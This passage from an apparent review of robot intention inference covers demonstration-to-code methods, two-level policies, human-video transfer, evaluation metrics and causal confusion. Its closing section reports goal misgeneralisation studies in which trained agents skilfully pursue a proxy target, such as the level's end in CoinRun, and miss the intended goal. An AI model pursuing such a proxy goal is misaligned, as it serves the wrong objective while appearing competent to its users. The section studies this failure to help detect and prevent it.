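The same arithmetic can make a function more likely because of a coincidence. If the handle happens to point north, as it would in one placement out of eight, a function that requires a north-facing handle becomes eight times as likely. The main protection is that the VLM probably won't propose such an odd requirement. A second demonstration also helps a great deal, because if the handle points any other way, the function fails the check and its probability drops to zero.

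### Thirty-five puzzles on a flat table

Zandonati and colleagues first tested RIR on 35 simulated tasks of moving coloured shapes around a flat table. In 25 of them, called *spatial* tasks, the main difficulty is working out which objects matter and where they should go. For example, a blue box may leave a corner only because a red circle has to go there, as in the cracker box problem. The other ten also need more complicated rules. In one, either the circles or the boxes go to the top right, depending on whether there is a triangle.

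The comparison method used the same VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It received the reconstructed scene and possible plans and could revise its answers, but it had no rationality score. The table shows how often the inferred function led to correct behaviour in new scenes.

| Tasks and demonstrations | RIR | Without the rationality score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one demonstration | 30.4% | 18.7% | 11.7 |
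| Spatial, three demonstrations | 58.9% | 22.4% | 36.4 |
| More complicated rules, three demonstrations | 24.0% | 14.5% | 9.5 |

The 36.4-point margin applies only to spatial tasks with three demonstrations. It is good evidence for the rationality score, since both methods used the same model and much the same information. The 9.5-point margin is much less certain because it is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

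Extra demonstrations helped RIR far more than they helped the VLM alone, perhaps because RIR uses them to rule out functions that fit the first demonstration by coincidence.

Zandonati and colleagues also asked people to describe the tasks in words after watching the same videos. RIR identified the task more often after three demonstrations than people did after one. RIR matched people if any of its five best functions could count as correct, but this comparison favours it, because each person gave only one answer.

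### Four tasks on a real robot

The real-world tasks were sorting blocks into bowls by colour, putting away fruit and utensils, tidying utensils and cans, and stacking blocks in rainbow order. A person demonstrated each task in two to four minutes by steering the robot arm with a virtual-reality headset. The new scenes contained different objects, layouts and clutter.

RIR found the right function for three of the four tasks, whether it had one demonstration or three. Planning with its functions produced correct behaviour in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. (One passage in the paper puts the 57% next to the single-demonstration result, but it is the result for three demonstrations.) Without the rationality score, the method never found the right function, and its success rate with three demonstrations was 10%. Zandonati and colleagues attribute those successes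 to luck, since a wrong goal can produce the right arrangement in some scenes.

Success on three of four tasks is encouraging, but with so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The difference from the VLM alone is more convincing because it appeared in both the simulated and real tasks.

Even with the right function, the planner sometimes failed to find a way through a cluttered scene. The 57% also leaves out execution errors by the physical robot. RIR's robot follows its whole plan without checking the result of each step, so it carries on after missing or dropping an object. These failed grasps were the main reason good plans failed when the robot ran them. They are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the robot, but have little to do with whether it inferred the demonstrator's intention correctly.

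The fixed planner limits which intentions RIR can infer. On the real robot, the planner's actions are picking up, placing and dropping, and its goals concern objects being on a surface, in a container or in the gripper. Stirring a pot achieves none of these conditions, so RIR cannot represent its purpose.

RIR also can't infer a goal that the person never achieves in any demonstration. If a person holds a mug over a coaster but puts it down somewhere else, "mug on coaster" gets a probability of zero. RIR can still infer the goal if the person puts the mug in the wrong place first, as long as it ends up on the coaster. Meltzoff's toddlers, by contrast, could complete an action after seeing only failed attempts. Zandonati and colleagues accept this limitation because checking only whether the goal was achieved is much faster than working out how close the person came.

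Finally, RIR can choose only among functions that the VLM has proposed. It scales their probabilities to add up to one, so if all the candidates are wrong, the least bad one can still appear nearly certain. The feedback between rounds can help the VLM propose better functions, but it doesn't guarantee that the VLM will propose the right one. RIR also discards the other candidates at the end, although a close second could be a good reason to ask the person what they meant.

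### Other ways to turn a demonstration into code

Several systems from 2026 use *coding agents*, language models that write programs, run them and fix what goes wrong. *RAPID* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives such an agent one video of a person doing a task and a written description. The agent divides the video into steps and writes a goal and a success test for each. It then builds a simulation of the scene, writes code for each step, and revises the code until it passes the tests in both the original scene and altered versions.

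The code describes effects on objects. For example, a program that flips a box against a wall and then pushes it into position calculates the push distance from where the box came to rest after the flip. Liu and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks with objects that the gripper couldn't initially grasp, using 50 new scenes per task. RAPID succeeded in 75.9% of trials on average, compared with 14.6% for an agent that wrote ordinary Python. Although the other agent could see the true success signal and practise in each test scene, it often relied on fixed distances. Without the altered scenes, RAPID's success rate fell to 53.2%.

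This is strong evidence that describing steps by their effects helps a robot reuse them, but much weaker evidence that RAPID can infer an unstated purpose, because the written description supplies part of that purpose. RAPID also doesn't compare the demonstration with what the person might have done instead. If the agent decides that the first step is to put the cracker box in storage, the simulation will help the robot do that reliably, even if the person was only moving the box out of the way.

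In *Encore*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what demonstrations add to an instruction. Their agent studies a few demonstrations, then writes a program and improves it over several trial runs. On tasks whose instructions didn't state the goal, no program succeeded without demonstrations. On LIBERO-PRO, the altered version of LIBERO, the agent's first attempt solved half the tasks with demonstrations but only one task without them. After revision, its programs reached 96.3%, compared with 89.3% for the strongest earlier agent using the same language model. Trial runs can therefore fix a poor method, but they help much less when the agent doesn't know what result to produce.

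A program can also record the result without the purpose. In *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) convert a demonstration into the paths of the objects that moved, the points where the person held them, and the final arrangement. They discard the person's own movements, so the same program can run on four different robot arms. In real trials, programs made from single human videos succeeded 36 times out of 40, compared with 22 for a version that received only the video's last frame as its goal. In the terms used earlier, this method is emulation. The cracker box moved, so the program includes its path whichever reading is right, although a person can edit the program before the robot runs it.

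*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) infers something closer to a script than a goal. Its method, ROTE, has a language model write programs that turn observations directly into actions. ROTE assigns a probability of $1-\epsilon$ to the action a program predicts and divides $\epsilon$ equally among the other actions. With five possible actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, each wrong prediction makes a program 36 times less likely relative to one that predicted the action correctly. ROTE saves a lot of computation because it doesn't need to run a planner for every possible goal. But a script for fetching mugs from the left cupboard will still lead there after somebody moves the mugs, unless it includes looking elsewhere.

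In *Pixel Code Policy*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) go further and write the whole robot policy as code, including how to find objects in the image and how to move. Their agent adjusts the code until it reproduces demonstrations that it didn't use for fitting. This is close to behavioural cloning, but with a program in place of a neural network. On 15 real tasks, the programs succeeded in 84.7% of trials, compared with 41.7% for π0.5 trained on the same demonstrations.

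It also needs many more demonstrations than RIR, because RIR's planner already has actions for picking things up and putting them down. When the task was to insert a small pin, which RIR's planner has no action for, programs written from 1, 10 and 50 demonstrations succeeded 0%, 50% and 95% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues' programs contain something like subgoals, since they check the outcome of each stage. One puts a toy back whenever a person removes it, and tries again if a grasp fails. A person can read and change such a program, but much of it may depend on how the original scene looked. The program for folding a dark-blue towel found the towel by its colour, so the agent had to rewrite that part, using one new demonstration, before the robot could fold a light-blue one.

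## Robot policies that work out the purpose and then the movement

Programs like these usually rely on a planner or a set of movement routines that someone has already built. A neural policy can instead learn from recordings both what to achieve and how to move. In a *two-level* policy, an upper module predicts the next subgoal from the scene and the instruction, and a lower module produces the movements to reach it. If $o$ is the camera image, $\ell$ the instruction and $g$ the subgoal, then

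$$\pi(a \mid o,\ell) = \sum_g p(g \mid o,\ell)\;\pi(a \mid o,g).$$

The subgoal can be a phrase, an image or a list of numbers. If a sugar box stands between the bowl and the stove, the upper module might output "move the sugar box aside", and the lower module would produce the reach and the grasp. The lower module can learn to move boxes from any task that involves a box, so a new task may need new examples only for the upper module.

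*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch et al., 2025) describes how π0.5 generates a phrase for the next step, then uses it as an extra input when generating the movement. The model learns the phrases from labels attached to short stretches of the demonstrations, so the quality of those labels limits the quality of its subgoals.

### Treating the outcome as the goal

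The lower module needs examples of actions paired with the goals they serve. *Goal relabelling* produces these from any recording by picking a state that the trajectory reached later and treating it as the goal. Training then minimises

$$-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\; g = s_{t+k})$$

for many choices of $t$ and $k$. A recording with 60 states gives 60 × 59 / 2, or 1,770, examples. Failures become useful too. If a robot misses the stove and leaves the bowl on the counter, it has still demonstrated how to put a bowl on a counter. Andrychowicz and colleagues popularised this idea in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), in which simulated robot arms learned to push and lift objects partly from their own failed attempts.

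Relabelling helps a policy learn how to reach states, but it is a poor way to infer what somebody wanted. When Meltzoff's experimenter dropped the beads outside the cylinder, relabelling would have made "beads on the table" his goal. Relabelling can also make an unreliable action look reliable. If a robot tosses a spoon at the sink and half the tosses go in, every recording with the goal "spoon in the sink" contains a successful toss. The policy may then learn to toss the spoon when carrying it would be safer.

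Corey Lynch and colleagues used relabelling to learn from *play*. People steered a simulated robot by remote control and did whatever they liked with the objects on a table. The learner cut the recordings into short windows and treated the end of each window as its goal. Because people may get from the same start to the same end in several ways, the method, Play-LMP, also gives the policy a *latent plan* $z$, a short list of numbers. One network, $q$, computes $z$ from the whole window $\tau$, and another, $p$, learns to predict it from the start and the goal alone. Training minimises

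$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g, z)\Big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z\mid s_0,g)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two networks' predictions differ, and $\beta$ here is just the weight on that difference. When the robot acts, it draws a plan from $p$ and follows it. This helps with the pillar problem, because $z$ can specify left or right.

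Lee, Mo and Han (2026) point out in *Act with Intent* that such plans are codes for reconstructing the recorded actions. The plan describes how to reach the goal, but the goal is still whatever state the window ended in, whether or not the person cared about every part of it.

### Demonstrators with a different body

In play data and other remote-control recordings, the demonstrator uses the robot's own body. When the demonstrator has a different body, the learner faces what Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn named the *correspondence problem*. Starting from a comparable situation, the learner must find its own actions for reaching subgoals that correspond to the demonstrator's. These subgoals can concern the body's positions, its actions or its effects on the world. The choice matters because a two-fingered gripper can't reproduce the posture of a human hand but can put a bowl in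 the same place.

Burnwal and colleagues distinguish between learners shaped differently from the demonstrator and learners that have the same shape but respond differently to commands, for example because the battery is low or the load is heavier. The second difference is milder. A robot with the same shape can try to visit the same states as the demonstrator about as often, without copying the commands. A robot with different joints first has to work out which of its states correspond to the demonstrator's.

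One solution translates the demonstration into *goal images*, pictures of what the robot's own camera should see next. Sharma, Pathak and Gupta (2019) built an early two-level system of this kind in *Third-Person Visual Imitation Learning via Decoupled Hierarchical Controller*. Its upper module takes two frames of a human video, about two seconds apart, and the robot's current view, and generates the view the robot should have two seconds later. The lower module compares the current view with the generated one and outputs 14 joint angles for the robot's two arms. The researchers trained the modules separately, on paired recordings of people and a robot doing the same tasks.

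With new objects in random places, the robot poured successfully in 60% of trials, compared with 8% and 15% for two methods without this division. A trial counted as a success if the robot made the pouring movement within 5 cm of the cup, so these figures don't measure how often the drink ended up in the cup. The lower module's average error was no higher on five new tasks than on the 15 it had trained on, which is good evidence that it can be shared between tasks. The upper module was more specific to its task and followed the human video frame by frame.

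Using *object motion* avoids generating images of the robot. The learner keeps only the objects' paths and finds its own movements to produce them, as in Hu and colleagues' programs.

A *learned progress measure* discards even the path the demonstrator took. Like the Universal Visual Decomposer, it uses an image network to compute a distance $d(x_t,g)$ between the current frame $x_t$ and a goal image $g$. *VIP* (Ma et al., 2022) trains the network on human videos so that this distance shrinks as a task nears completion. The robot can receive a reward of $d(x_t,g)-d(x_{t+1},g)$ at each step. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential shaping, and the total is $d(x_0,g)-d(x_T,g)$, which depends only on the first and last frames. A robot can therefore get the full reward with movements that no person would make. But if the network also responds to the human hand in the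 goal image, the robot can never bring the distance to zero, because its own frames contain no human hand.

### How far human video goes

Many of the best recent results come from translating human movement on a large scale, with little or no explicit inference about goals. Kareer and colleagues treated people as one more kind of robot. They recorded 3 to 5 hours of people doing each of four tasks, estimated their hand positions, and trained π0.5 on this data together with robot recordings of similar tasks. Each human recording showed something the robot data lacked, such as a new kitchen, new objects or a new rule.

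| Task, and what only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

For the spice rack and the dresser, the researchers could add human video to each level of the policy separately, and adding it to both worked best. With human video only in the upper level, the robot received sensible subgoals but misapplied them, such as by picking up a spice bottle that was already on the tray when told to pick one up. With human video only in the lower level, the upper level kept outputting the subgoal of picking up a bottle long after the robot had done so. A robot therefore needs both a correct subgoal and the ability to connect it with the right objects in the scene.

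The egg task is more surprising because the researchers didn't use the upper level for it, so the lower level learned to sort by colour without any module that predicts what to do next. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that a cloned policy can behave as if it tracked a goal when its training data makes that the easiest solution. The human video helped only if π0.5 had already trained on varied robot data. It didn't help with none or a quarter of that variety.

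*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, 20,854 hours of first-person human video. Software estimated the person's wrist and finger positions and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 moving joints. Increasing the video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours raised the average score on the robot tasks from 0.30 to 0.71. After further training on a smaller set of tasks that both people and robots had performed, the policy reached 88% on folding a shirt, a task outside that set, with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Zheng and colleagues call this a success rate, but their appendix describes partial credit for these trials, so it may be an average score rather than the share of shirts fully folded.

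Human video still works poorly as a full replacement for robot data. In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026), human video raised success by an average of 20 percentage points, but policies with no robot data for the task succeeded only about 20% of the time. *EgoVLA* (2025) describes a policy that can't run on a robot until it has been trained on some robot data. Fine finger movements are especially hard to convert. *RealDexUMI* (2026) found that rich recordings of human hands weren't sufficient, and had people wear the robot's hand and control it directly. Even transfer between robots is difficult. *SkelWAM* (2026) reports 43.3% success on ten robot bodies absent from training, compared with 7.1% for the best earlier method.

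Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can attempt a new task after one demonstration, without retraining. The demonstration lasts 3 to 12 seconds, and a person can give it with handheld grippers, which removes much of the correspondence problem. According to IoT Tech News, the success rate averaged 59% over ten tasks, which the company describes as simple and short.

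The most suggestive result appears in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026), a Chinese news article that describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When the researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the dustpan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. A robot that had learned only the sweeping movement wouldn't do that. This is a single anecdote, though, and doesn't show how often the robot would succeed.

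Paxton (2026) argues in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that a demonstration on the same hardware is a nearly ideal way to specify a task, because language leaves out many details, such as exactly where the milk goes in the fridge. A demonstration does supply these details of movement and placement, but it doesn't specify which of them matter.

### What Intention Distillation adds

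In these papers, "intent" can mean something much narrower than a goal. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses human videos to teach robots to recover from failures. Its "corrective intent" is four numbers describing how much corrective movement remains over the next moments. These numbers omit the direction of movement because that has to suit the robot's body, and the paper states that they aren't a semantic label.

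Lee and colleagues define intent as the local objective that the upcoming behaviour should achieve under the instruction. Their method, Intention Distillation, has three main stages and uses a vision-language model as a teacher during training. The teacher processes about 1.6 seconds of a demonstration at a time.

1. **Interpretation.** The teacher, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, receives the current image, the instruction, a rough description of the arm's motion and the video of the segment. The prompt asks it to work out what changes and why this advances the task, and then to write one sentence about the outcome.
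2. **Extraction.** The program saves the activity in the teacher's middle layer while it reads this evidence, averaged into eight vectors. These are the intent target. The program also saves vectors for the written sentence and for the segment's final image.
3. **Recovery.** The robot policy's *action decoder*, the part that generates movement, gets eight extra vectors of its own. These can draw on the image, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, but not on the future video. Halfway through the decoder, they have to match the teacher's vectors, and the remaining layers use them to produce the action.

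If $\hat I_k$ is the decoder's version of vector $k$ and $I_k^\star$ the teacher's, the loss for the match is

$$\mathcal{L}_I = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\big(1-\cos(\hat I_k, I_k^\star)\big),$$

which is zero when every pair points in the same direction. The decoder also learns to predict the vectors for the sentence and the final image. The ordinary loss for reproducing the demonstrated action remains, so this is still behavioural cloning with extra targets.

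Two further devices make the decoder depend on the intent vectors. In half the training updates, the part that generates the action can't see the image or the instruction directly, so that information has to pass through the vectors. In those updates, the program also swaps in the vectors from another example and applies the penalty

$$\max(0,\; 0.05 + D_{\text{right}} - D_{\text{swap}}),$$

where $D_{\text{right}}$ and $D_{\text{swap}}$ are the prediction errors with the right and the swapped vectors. If the errors are 0.30 and 0.32, the penalty is 0.03. It disappears once the swap raises the error by at least 0.05. After training, the teacher is no longer needed, and the policy takes only about 10% longer to compute each action.

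With NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 as the starting policy, the success rate rose from 64.3% to 84.7% on SimplerEnv-Bridge, a simulated benchmark with four tasks. It rose from 64.1% to 70.3% on the 24 household tasks of RoboCasa Kitchen and from 62.0% to 68.7% on four real tasks. With π0.5 as the starting policy, it rose by 6.5 points on each simulated benchmark.

The largest of these gains comes mostly from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket, where success rose from 36% to 96%. The other three Bridge tasks improved by about 7 points on average, much like the results elsewhere, so a gain of 6 or 7 points is a better guide to what the method usually adds. The error ranges for the simulated results come from repeated evaluations, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the policies again.

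Lee and colleagues say a two-cube stacking task gives their clearest real-world evidence that intent helps a robot move from one stage to the next. The two policies brought the first cube to the centre about equally often, but the new policy finished the stack in 80% of trials and the other in 74%. With 50 trials each, that is a difference of three trials, which could easily be chance.

### Does the vector encode an intention?

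To test whether the policy uses the recovered vectors, Lee and colleagues replaced all eight with zeros. Success on SimplerEnv-Bridge fell from 85.5% to 45.5%, well below the original policy's 61.5% in the same evaluation. The decoder clearly depends on the vectors, but the training was designed to produce that dependence, and in half of it all information about the scene had to pass through them. Replacing them with zeros would therefore cause a large drop even if they contained only the spoon's position. The zeros may also reduce success because the decoder never received them in training.

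Comparisons between versions of the policy say more about whether the teacher's interpretation helps.

| Version of the policy | Success on Bridge |
|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% |
| Predicts the teacher's sentence and the final image, no intent vectors | 60.0% |
| Intent vectors with no target of their own | 57.0% |
| Intent vectors match the final image | 68.0% |
| Intent vectors match the teacher, no swap penalty | 74.0% |
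| Full method | 85.5% |

The versions at 57.0% and 74.0% have the same extra vectors and forced route, and neither has the swap penalty. They differ only in whether the vectors have to match the teacher's. The 17-point gap is good evidence that the teacher supplies useful information and that the gain isn't just due to extra capacity.

That information may not be a purpose, though. The teacher processes its input in order, so its activity on the evidence is complete before it generates any explanation. Success was lower, at 79.5%, when Lee and colleagues took the target from the teacher's reasoning and answer instead of from this earlier activity. Predicting the teacher's sentence and the final image without the intent vectors didn't help. The request for a purpose comes before the video in the prompt, so it could affect how the teacher processes the evidence. Still, these results fit a simpler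 explanation, that the policy benefits from a rich summary of what is about to happen.

Lee and colleagues also examined what the vectors contain. A simple classifier using the vectors identified which of the four Bridge tasks was under way 86.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% when the vectors had no target. This is weak evidence that the vectors encode intention, because the tasks involve different objects and instructions, so encoding "spoon" would be enough to identify the task. A better test compared pairs of episodes at the same stage. The vectors were more alike when the robot pursued the same objective with different movements (similarity of 0.150) than when it pursued different objectives with similar movements (−0.017). The vectors therefore encode more than the movement, though they could still be encoding the objects rather than the intention.

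Editing the vectors gives more direct evidence. The researchers replaced only the components that distinguish one task from another. Success stayed at 84.5% when the replacements came from other episodes of the same task but fell to 45.2% when they came from a different task, so the content of these components matters. It doesn't seem to determine the goal alone, though, because the robot still completed the original task nearly half the time after the change. The unchanged instruction probably helped, since the decoder has direct access to it after training.

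Changing the components that represent progress had a more specific effect. When the inserted components came from an early stage, the robot hovered over the carrot without grasping it. When they came from a late stage, it moved to the towel and pressed down with an empty gripper, as if placing the spoon it hadn't picked up. This is strong evidence that the vectors track the stage of the task. The method itself caused some of the failures, since success also dropped, to 32% in the stacking task, when the inserted components matched the robot's actual stage.

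Finally, a separate network generated descriptions of the purpose from the vectors. It scored 0.69 for naming the right objects and 0.43 for naming the right change, where 1 is perfect. Together, the tests suggest that the vectors encode which objects matter, how far the task has progressed, and some of what should happen to the objects. This information is useful for control, but it doesn't fully capture the purpose of the action.

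The design also makes some purposes hard to infer. In the cracker box recording, a 1.6-second segment might show the box nearing the storage area, well before the bowl moves, and the teacher would have to explain it without seeing what came next. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that goals are nested, that their method learns only from successful demonstrations, and that nothing corrects the teacher if its interpretation is wrong. The policy also can't track two possible objectives at once when the situation is ambiguous.

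### Asking for a purpose instead of an action

A robot that understands purposes should be able to act on a stated one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, tested this by wording the same 120 simulated tasks in different ways. An instruction could state the action ("put the banana in the bowl"), the outcome ("the banana should be in the bowl") or only the purpose ("I want to clear the table"). The policy π0.5 succeeded in 38.0% of trials when the instruction stated the action, 33.5% when it stated the outcome and 22.8% when it stated only the purpose. Stating only the purpose instead of the action thus reduced successes by two fifths. Two other policies showed the same pattern.

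The policy handled descriptions well when it could resolve them visually. Calling something "the bin on the left" instead of naming it directly lowered performance by only 2.8 points, while leaving out the object or destination lowered it by 11.1. The small loss for instructions that described outcomes also suggests that a goal-inference system could pass the desired state to an existing policy without specifying every action.

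Part of the 15.2 points may come from ambiguity in the request. "I want the objects sorted by colour" doesn't specify which colour goes in which bin, so a person might also choose the arrangement that the test counts as wrong. A fairer measure of understanding would accept any result that serves the stated purpose, or compare the robot with people given the same request.

People leave a lot unsaid when they give instructions. Xu and Wu showed 50 participants videos of 15 tasks and asked how they would instruct another person to do them. For tasks with one step, the instructions averaged 9.1 words and spelled out the step. For tasks with three or more, they averaged only 15.8 words and separately mentioned about a fifth of the steps. The policies, however, work better when every step is listed. On tasks that allowed a collective description, such as "put all the yellow objects in the left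 bin", π0.5 scored 10.4 points lower with that description than with a list of every step.

All three policies did better when they received the steps one at a time than when they received a complete list, and better still when the arm returned to its starting position between steps. For π0.5, that return added 11.8 points, although it gave the robot no new information about the task. Some failures that look like misunderstandings are therefore failures to carry out a step from an unfamiliar position. Xu and Wu also report that π0.5's prediction of subtasks reduces the drop in performance when steps are left out but doesn't eliminate it, so an upper level doesn't guarantee that a robot can work out the steps a person left unsaid.

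## Testing whether the recovered goal is the right one

A robot that has inferred the wrong goal can still put the bowl where the user wanted it. Researchers can check an inferred goal in several ways, but a wrong goal can score well on most of them.

### Prediction, probability and lost value

*Held-out likelihood* is the probability a model assigns to demonstrations left out of its training. Researchers can compute it without knowing the true goal, so they can use it for mice as well as robots. A low score suggests the model has missed something about the behaviour, but a high score shows only that it predicts more behaviour of the same kind. In the example of the bowl and the counter, held-out recordings from the original kitchen cannot distinguish reward A from reward B, no matter how many there are.

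When the learner chooses from a list of goals, researchers can track the probability it assigns to the true goal as it observes more actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report this probability a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each trajectory, along with how often the true goal ranks first. An early answer is more useful to a helper than a late one, so *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) rewards its observer for the total probability it assigns to the true goal over the whole episode.

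Rankings can hide overconfidence. Suppose cars on a roundabout are equally likely to take either of two exits, and nothing reveals which until they turn off. One program gives each exit a probability of 0.5, while another picks an exit at random and gives it 0.95. If ties are broken at random, both rank the right exit first half the time. The *Brier score* tells them apart:

$$\sum_g (p_g - y_g)^2,$$

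where $p_g$ is the probability of goal $g$, and $y_g$ is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The cautious program always scores 0.5, and the confident one averages 0.91. *WoRD* (2026), whose tests include roundabout traffic, also measures whether a program settles on one goal while the evidence is still ambiguous. One type of neural network did so often, despite a competitive Brier score.

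A program that returns several goals at once, as GPT-OSS-20B did, has more chances to be right. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) therefore reports accuracy, the average number of goals returned, and the percentage of returned goals that are correct.

For a reward function, researchers can measure how much value a robot loses by acting on it. If $r$ is the true reward and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the inferred one, the loss, or *regret*, is

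$$V^{*}(r) - V^{\hat\pi}(r),$$

the most total reward anyone could expect minus what $\hat\pi$ can expect. Harmless errors, such as doubling every reward, don't affect it. The loss depends on where the robot works, though. Acting on reward B instead of reward A costs nothing in the original kitchen, but costs 8 in the kitchen with the deep sink. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore report the largest loss over a whole set of environments. Researchers need the true reward to compute regret, which mostly limits it to simulations.

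A stricter standard is *equivalence*, which requires the inferred task to call for the same behaviour as the true one in every scene the robot might encounter. Comparing the wording isn't enough to test this, because "bowl on stove" and "path clear, then bowl on stove" lead to the same actions if the planner clears obstacles anyway. Running a planner on both tasks can compare their behaviour in many scenes, but usually not in all of them.

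Success in new scenes is the measure closest to what a user cares about, but it also depends on how well the robot executes its plan. Zandonati and colleagues' robot, for example, had the right goal but missed its grasps.

### Scoring boundaries

For a method that divides demonstrations into steps, the usual test is to compare its boundaries with ones that people marked. Suppose the true boundaries are at 4.0 and 9.0 seconds and a program predicts 4.3, 6.5 and 9.8. A prediction is correct if it lies within some tolerance of a true boundary, and each true boundary can match only one prediction. *Precision* is the share of predictions that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true boundaries found. F1 combines them:

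$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

| Tolerance | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 4.3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.4 |
| 1 second | 4.3 and 9.8 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 |

The same predictions get twice the F1 score with the looser tolerance, so F1 scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same tolerance. A loose tolerance also rewards guessing. A program that marks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds without using the video scores 0.57 with a tolerance of 1 second.

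F1 counts the prediction at 6.5 seconds as a mistake, but the program may have found a real fine-grained step where people marked only coarse ones. Even perfect boundaries wouldn't show why the person moved the cracker box.

### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Suppose a robot with the right goal and a robot with the wrong one would each succeed in 95% of scenes like the demonstrations. A success then multiplies the odds that a robot has the right goal by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so even a hundred successes leave the odds unchanged. In a scene where the right goal still leads to success 95% of the time but the wrong one does only 10% of the time, a single success multiplies the odds by 9.5.

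Standard robot tests contain many scenes of the first kind. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on the LIBERO tasks without instructions. It succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 96.9% with instructions, because the scene alone often indicates which task the robot learned there. In the part of LIBERO where every task starts from the same scene, it succeeded only 10.2% of the time without instructions. That part is therefore a much better test of whether a policy uses the instruction.

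### Mistaking a by-product for a reason

Sometimes a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this *causal confusion* and illustrates it with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose a camera records ten frames per second and the driver brakes for two seconds. The light is on in every braking frame except the first, so the rule "brake when the light is on" is right in 19 of the 20 braking frames. A car that follows this rule never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes.

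De Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the video game Pong. Both policies in a pair had the same network design and demonstrations, but one also received the previous action as input, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. The policy with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted held-out demonstrations better than the other policy but played worse.

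They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. Although the collision counts varied widely, the policy with past positions also drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

They tried to fix this by testing different explanations. With $n$ inputs, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They trained one network that could act on any of these sets, ran it with different sets, and favoured the inputs that led to more reward. In the two simplest tasks, this found the true causes within tens of attempts. But it requires a score for each attempt, which a learner with only demonstrations doesn't have. They also tried asking the expert what to do in the states where the candidate policies disagreed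 most. That helped in the same two tasks but not in the video games.

Causal confusion is still a problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known case has needed either its own fix or expensive questioning of the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. The paper describes a new case, in which a small network learns to correct an existing robot policy. If the policy proposes moving 3 cm and the operator moves 5 cm, the network should output the difference, 2 cm. The network receives the policy's proposal as an input, so it can get the "minus 3" part exactly right by copying the proposal and reversing its sign. More data can't remove this shortcut, because the copied part is always correct.

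Researchers have made more progress with irrelevant visual cues. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that robot policies built on different vision-language models differ a lot in how much they rely on cues such as the camera's viewpoint. Its training method discourages this reliance and often eliminated it.

Causal confusion can affect learned reward functions as well as learned policies. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes it in rewards learned from people's comparisons of trajectories, even with large numbers of comparisons.

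### Skilled pursuit of the wrong target

An agent may also keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using agents that learned by trial and error from a correct reward, without demonstrations. In the video game CoinRun, an agent must get past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

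Two other experiments had similar results. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was sensible. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

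Success rates can hide the fact that an agent has learned the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level collected 59% of coins placed elsewhere. A baseline agent collected 56%, since agents often run into the coin by accident, so the 59% is little evidence that the trained agent was seeking the coin.

More varied training scenes help, but the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

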